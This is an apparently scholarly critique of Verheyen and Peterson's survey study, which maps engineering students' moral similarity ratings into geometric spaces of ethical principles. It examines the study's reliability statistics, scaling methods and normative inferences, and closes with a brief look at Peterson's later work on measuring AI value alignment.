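The positions of the cases matter more for the theory. Verheyen and Peterson had chosen two cases for each principle with little obvious content in common, yet each pair lay close together. They argue that there would be no reason for the paired cases to be so close unless the students had noticed what they shared morally. In two dimensions, however, the autonomy and fairness cases formed a single group. The principle choices show the same overlap, since autonomy was the most popular alternative to fairness for the SpaceX case. Verheyen and Peterson needed three dimensions to draw a separate region for each of the five principles.

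The drop in stress is only weak evidence for a third dimension. Adding a dimension always allows stress to fall, because the points have more room to move. Stress fell by 43% in Survey A and 47% in Survey B, but it also fell by an average of 40% for the random tables. A better argument for the third dimension is that, in both surveys, it separates two pairs of cases that Verheyen and Peterson had expected to differ.

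The maps from Survey A and Survey B look alike once rotated to the same orientation, even though the surveys ordered the tasks differently. Verheyen and Peterson infer that the same considerations shaped the ratings in both, since random or widely diverging judgments would almost certainly have produced different maps. That is right about random judgments, but diverging judgments would still produce roughly the same map, because two large groups from the same course will contain roughly the same mixture of students who compare danger and students who compare burdens, and so will have similar average ratings.

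Verheyen and Peterson also made maps from the principle choices alone. For each student, they scored a pair of cases 1 if the student had applied the same principle to both and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores, subtracted the averages from 1 to get dissimilarities, and applied interval MDS as before. The resulting maps closely resemble the three-dimensional maps from the similarity ratings. The paired cases cluster in both, and cases to which students seldom applied the same principle are also far apart in the similarity ratings. This resemblance supports the descriptive claim better than the matches on the first student map do, because the two sets of maps come from separate answers and could have differed. However, Verheyen and Peterson compare the maps by eye and give no figure for the resemblance.

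### Why five principles?

Lokhorst is right that, geometrically, the number five isn't special. Any set of paradigm cases divides the whole map into Voronoi regions, so the fact that five principles cover the map is no evidence that five is the right number.

He also says that nothing depends on how many principles Peterson uses, because the construction would still work with one more or one fewer. This goes too far. Without the sustainability principle, the construction would still work, but the Ten Mile Creek reservoir would be assigned to the next nearest paradigm case. People would then have to judge the project by a different standard, and the advice would change.

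Lokhorst also wonders why Peterson didn't let a standard statistical method, such as factor analysis or principal component analysis, pick out the principles. Peterson's technique, which Abdi says is also called "Principal Coordinates Analysis", is closely related to principal component analysis. But these methods find dimensions, and the number of dimensions doesn't determine the number of principles, since a flat map can hold five regions or fifty.

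Cluster analysis, which sorts items into groups, would be more relevant. Verheyen and Peterson mention it as a way to decide when two cases differ enough to need different principles, but they leave that question open. They concede that the overlap between autonomy and fairness in two dimensions could be a reason to prefer a simpler space with four principles. However, they think it may be hard to formulate one principle that captures intuitions about both fairness and autonomy without including the values behind the other three. This worry about wording is sensible, but it isn't evidence that respondents see fairness and autonomy as two principles.

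Because Verheyen and Peterson chose two cases for each of five principles, their map could show that some of the five belong together but was unlikely to reveal a sixth. They suggest adding cases typical of other principles and checking whether these lie far enough from the existing ones. To choose between four principles and five, it would help to have more cases that raise a concern about freedom or equality but not both, such as a rule that restricts everybody's freedom equally.

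They are more confident that one principle isn't enough to explain the ratings. If people followed a single principle, such as Kant's categorical imperative, they argue, people would rate all the cases that satisfied it as fully similar to one another and maximally dissimilar to all the cases that violated it. They found no such polarised ratings. But the argument assumes that people with one principle can only sort cases into right and wrong. A utilitarian could find two wrong acts dissimilar because one does far more harm than the other, or because the harm comes about in a different way. The graded ratings count against a crude version of the single-principle view, but they are consistent with a more careful version.

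## How stable the maps are and what may be inferred from them

Shrader-Frechette and Lokhorst doubt that people judge moral similarity by a common standard. The maps alone can't settle this, because they are made from average ratings, which can hide disagreement. But every student in the 2020 study rated all 45 pairs, so one can compare any two students' ratings directly.

### Reliable averages, weak agreement

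Verheyen and Peterson report a reliability of .99 for the averaged similarity ratings in both versions of their survey. If they repeated the survey with another group of the same size from the same population, the new averages should correlate with the old ones at about .99. Individual students agreed far less, with an average correlation between two students' ratings of .29 in Survey A and .23 in Survey B.

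These figures are compatible, and the Spearman-Brown formula shows why. If the ratings of N people correlate with each other at r on average, the reliability of their combined average is

Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The formula follows from dividing each student's ratings into a part common to the group and a part peculiar to that student. If the ratings have a variance of 1, the common part has a variance of r and the peculiar part 1 − r. Averaging the ratings of N students leaves the common part unchanged, but the peculiar parts mostly cancel out, which reduces their variance to (1 − r)/N. The reliability is the common part's share of the average's variance, r / (r + (1 − r)/N), which is the same formula rearranged. For Survey A this gives .29 / (.29 + .71/173), or .986.

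Verheyen and Peterson applied the formula to correlations between halves of the sample. Starting from single students gives almost the same results:

| Group | Students | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A, everyone | 173 | .986 | .99 |
| Survey A, half | 86 | .972 | .97 |
| Survey A, a tenth | 17 | .874 | .88 |
| Survey B, everyone | 219 | .985 | .99 |
| Survey B, half | 109 | .970 | .97 |
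| Survey B, a tenth | 22 | .868 | .86 |

Verheyen and Peterson argue that the .97 for half the data shows that the reliability isn't an artefact of "simply having a large number of participants". But half the data still means at least 86 people, and .97 is what the formula predicts for a group that size. With 173 students, even an average correlation of .05 would give a reliability of .90.

The reliability does show that the students' answers had something in common. If they hadn't, both r and the reliability would have been zero, however many students took part. This refutes the most extreme version of Shrader-Frechette's objection, that different people's answers "don't make logical contact".

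Her worry about averaging still applies. Suppose again that half the students compare cases by danger and the other half by burdens. Two students' judgments correlate at .58 if they use the same standard and at zero if they don't. About half of all pairs use the same standard, so the average correlation is .29 and the reliability is .99, as in Survey A, although the two halves have no standard in common. Verheyen and Peterson rightly call stable averages a requirement for a map that represents a shared structure, but stable averages aren't enough to show that a map represents one.

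The low correlations also don't prove that the students disagreed about ethics. Someone who hurries through 45 comparisons may rate a pair 3 and, an hour later, rate the same pair 5. If students' ratings correlated at only .5 with their own ratings on a second attempt, the ratings of two students with identical moral views would also correlate at .5, and the observed correlation of .29 would correspond to an underlying agreement of .29/.5, or .58. Verheyen and Peterson didn't have students rate any pair twice, so it's unclear how much of the variation is moral disagreement and how much is noise.

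The students also agreed only moderately on which principle to pick for each case. Verheyen and Peterson measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The published percentages for Survey A imply that two randomly chosen students picked the same principle for a case about 55% of the time, against 19% by chance. Kappa is therefore (.55 − .19)/(1 − .19), or .44. In Survey B it was .47. Agreement would probably be lower on ordinary cases, because each of these ten cases was supposed to be typical of a single principle.

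### Stretching the map to fit each student

Verheyen and Peterson address the worry about averaging more directly with individual differences scaling (INDSCAL). It computes one map for the whole group and gives each student a weight for each of the map's dimensions. Multiplying the coordinates by a student's weights stretches or compresses the map to fit that student's ratings.

Students can share such a map and still disagree about which principle to apply. Put a new case at (0, 0), a fairness paradigm case at (3, 0) and a precautionary one at (0, 4):

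| Student | Weights | Distance to fairness | Distance to precaution | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 and 1 | 3 | 4 | Fairness |
| Ben | 1.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Precaution |

Ann and Ben recognise the same dimensions, but Peterson's rule gives them different principles. Even a perfect INDSCAL result would establish only common dimensions, and the theory also requires common regions.

In the 2020 data, the INDSCAL group maps looked very similar to the maps made from averages. The smallest weight any student had on any dimension was .76 in Survey A and .86 in Survey B. This is some evidence against the idea of two separate camps, since a student who cared only about danger should have had a low weight on any dimension that captured burdens.

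Because there were no near-zero weights, Verheyen and Peterson also conclude that everybody's ratings matched the group map to some extent. That inference looks weak. They report a stress value for each person, so they evidently used a version of INDSCAL that fits distances directly. In that version, near-zero weights on every dimension would put all ten cases at almost the same point, which would be a poor fit even for a student who clicked at random, because every dissimilarity is above zero. Random clicking would probably lead to middling weights on every dimension. One could check this by shuffling each student's ratings and rerunning the analysis, but Verheyen and Peterson don't report such a check, or how high the stress was for a typical student.

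They found that students who chose more unintended principles had ratings that fitted the group map less well. The correlation was .31 in Survey A and .26 or .35 in Survey B, depending on the number of dimensions. Their explanation is that students who think other principles apply also see different similarities.

Carelessness could produce the same correlation. If each student's ten choices had been independent, about 2.5% of students in Survey A and 3.4% in Survey B would have chosen all ten intended principles, based on multiplying the published shares. In fact, 8% and 10% did. Some students were evidently much better than others at spotting the intended principle, perhaps because they read more carefully or already knew Peterson's list. One student in Survey B passed the attention checks despite giving every pair the same rating.

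### How many cases and students a map needs

The 2020 study used two cases for each of five principles, so there are 32 ways to pick one case per principle. Verheyen and Peterson mapped each of these sets. The large majority failed the permutation test, meaning that the real ratings didn't fit a map significantly better than shuffled ones. The separate sample of 204 students, who rated only the cases about cars, Challenger, Ten Mile Creek, Chinese censorship and rural broadband, led to the same conclusion. Verheyen and Peterson infer that the structure in the full maps is "mostly local" and comes mainly from the closeness of the two cases for each principle.

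But a map of five cases was almost bound to fail this test in three dimensions. Five points have 15 coordinates, but six of these set only the map's position and orientation, so nine affect the distances. Interval MDS adds an adjustable constant, making ten adjustable quantities for ten dissimilarities, so nearly any ten numbers will fit, shuffled or not. The test is only a little stricter in two dimensions, with eight quantities for ten numbers. The full three-dimensional maps have 25 quantities for 45 numbers and are much easier to test. The failures are therefore weak evidence that the five principles have no stable arrangement relative to each other.

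Verheyen and Peterson have a better reason for calling the structure local, which is that small dissimilarities fitted the distances on the full maps better than large ones did. This affects Peterson's rule because the borders between regions depend on the distances between cases for different principles. If a new case is very close to the censorship case, the map probably assigns it reliably, but if it is 3.1 from one paradigm case and 3.4 from another, the choice of principle depends on the distances that the map represents least accurately.

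The maps made from principle choices give some reason to trust the larger distances, because they arrange the five groups of cases in broadly the same way as the similarity ratings do. Verheyen and Peterson compare the procedure behind these maps to free sorting, in which people put items into piles and the researcher counts how often two items share a pile. If every student had chosen the intended principle for every case, all cases for different principles would have been equally far apart, so the arrangement of the groups comes entirely from students who chose something else. For example, SpaceX is close to the autonomy cases because 17–23% of students applied autonomy to it.

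The map made from the principle choices in version A of the survey and the map made from the similarity ratings in version B also look alike. Each group gave these answers in its first task, so students couldn't have adjusted them to match their answers to the other task. This is the best evidence in the study that similarity and principle choice are related, at least for cases selected to be typical.

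A map also needs enough respondents. Verheyen and Peterson drew 100 random samples of various sizes from each survey, made maps from them, and counted how many failed the stress test against random numbers, the permutation test, or both:

| Students per sample | 2D, Survey A | 2D, Survey B | 3D, Survey A | 3D, Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 40 | 19% | 14% | 28% | 9% |
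| 80 | 6% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

Samples of about 20 had an average reliability of .86 to .88, which many psychologists would accept, yet between 30% and 50% of the samples failed. Survey A samples failed more often than Survey B samples, although Survey A students agreed more with each other. Agreement on the ratings evidently doesn't guarantee that the ratings fit a map with two or three dimensions.

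These figures cast some doubt on the map from the first student survey, in which only 30 to 52 students rated each pair. Another source of error in that survey was that different students rated different pairs, so a student who tended to give low numbers lowered only a few of the averages. In 2020 such a student lowered all 45 averages equally, which does not change the map in interval MDS.

All the reliability figures apply to other samples from the same population, engineering students in one course at one Texas university. Two of the ten cases are about Texas towns, and these students may have had opinions about fracking or SpaceX that students elsewhere would lack. Since Verheyen and Peterson collected no demographic data, they couldn't check whether men and women, or American and international students, produced different maps.

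The same researchers drew the 204 additional students from the same course, so this isn't an independent replication. Verheyen and Peterson have published their data, materials and analysis scripts, so others can easily repeat the analysis or run the survey elsewhere. Verheyen and Peterson also predict that the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress would form a similar map for medical cases. Testing this prediction would be informative, especially if someone who favours neither set of principles selected the cases.

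### From ratings to norms

Verheyen and Peterson accept Hume's Law, the view that no "ought" follows from purely descriptive premises, and deny that they have tried to derive one. They think the maps can still help indirectly with normative questions, both by checking whether people are coherent, in the sense of applying the same principle to cases they find similar, and by analysing new cases, assuming that people's similarity ratings are reasonably accurate.

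Coherence is a modest and useful aim, but group data can't show whether anyone achieves it. Here three people all rate cases X and Y as very similar:

| Person | Principle for X | Principle for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fairness | Autonomy |
| 2 | Autonomy | Fairness |
| 3 | Fairness | Fairness |
| Majority | Fairness | Fairness |

The majority treats like cases alike even though two of the three people don't. In the 2020 study each student did both tasks, so one could test each student's coherence separately. The correlation between stress and unintended choices doesn't test coherence, because it measures how far students conform to the intended scheme. A student who saw all ten cases in an unusual but consistent way would be coherent but do badly on both measures.

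Verheyen and Peterson describe similar cases as cases in the same region, but two cases can be very close and still lie on opposite sides of a border. If the paradigm cases are at 0 and 10 on a line, the border is at 5. A case at 4.9 then gets the same principle as one at −3 but not the same as one at 5.1, although treating like cases alike would seem to require the opposite.

Using several paradigm cases per principle lessens this problem. Two per principle give 32 ways of drawing the borders, and the proportion of these in which a case falls under a principle roughly measures how far the principle applies to it. A case near a border might fall under fairness in 24 of the 32 and autonomy in the other 8. But the proportion depends on which paradigm cases the researchers happened to include, so it would be risky to treat it as a precise measure.

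To get from the ratings to advice about a new case, one needs an argument like this:

1. People rate the new case as more similar to a certain paradigm case than to any other.
2. People's similarity ratings are, on average, reasonably accurate.
3. We already know which principle to apply to the paradigm case.
4. We ought to analyse a new case by the principle of the most similar paradigm case.
5. So we ought to apply that principle to the new case.

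Only the first premise comes from a survey. Verheyen and Peterson name the second as the bridge between "is" and "ought", but the argument also relies on the fourth. Shea and followers of Beauchamp and Childress would reject the fourth because it ignores every principle except one. The argument doesn't violate Hume's Law, because its normative content comes from premises that the surveys don't support.

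High reliability does not show that the second premise is true, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most students overlook the interests of future generations, surveying a thousand more like them will make the average more stable but not more accurate. The 2020 students read the same descriptions and took the same course, so they quite likely share errors, and there is no independent measure of moral similarity that would expose them.

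Verheyen and Peterson also discuss the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that one finds one's duty by balancing conflicting principles. They concede that their account doesn't capture this balancing, and say that similarity ratings describe the situation after it. Peterson had objected to Beauchamp and Childress that nobody can say what "weighing" principles means. But if respondents balance the principles before they give a rating, his method still depends on weighing, and nobody can inspect how they do it.

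The coherence check may work better in law, which Verheyen and Peterson suggest as another application. Judges in common law systems compare new cases with earlier ones, and their rulings are on record. If legal experts rated two cases as very similar and the courts had decided them differently, that would be a reason to re-examine the rulings, though it wouldn't show which one was wrong.

### Measuring alignment by distance

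Peterson has since used the geometric approach to ask how well technologies match human values. His CV lists a 2024 article, *How to measure value alignment in AI*, written with Gärdenfors, the inventor of conceptual spaces. In a 2025 article, *Aligning Technology with Human Values*, Peterson extends the question from AI to all technologies. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he combines conceptual spaces with social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective ones. He argues that alignment can be measured on a cardinal scale, where the size of a difference is meaningful, as it is with temperature. None of the later titles in his CV, which runs to August 2026, mentions another survey of moral similarity.

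The rule of the nearest paradigm case requires only that the ratings put the distances in the right order. A cardinal measure of alignment based on distances in a moral space also requires the sizes of those distances to be right, including the larger ones, which the 2020 maps captured less accurately.

In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), Peterson describes plans for a "scorecard" to help determine whether one AI system is better aligned with moral values than another. Such a comparison would have to specify whose values count. If an AI system reproduced the average ratings from Survey A perfectly, its ratings would correlate with a typical student's at about .54, the square root of .29. The system would agree with students considerably more than they agree with each other, but it would still differ from most students on many of the pairs.
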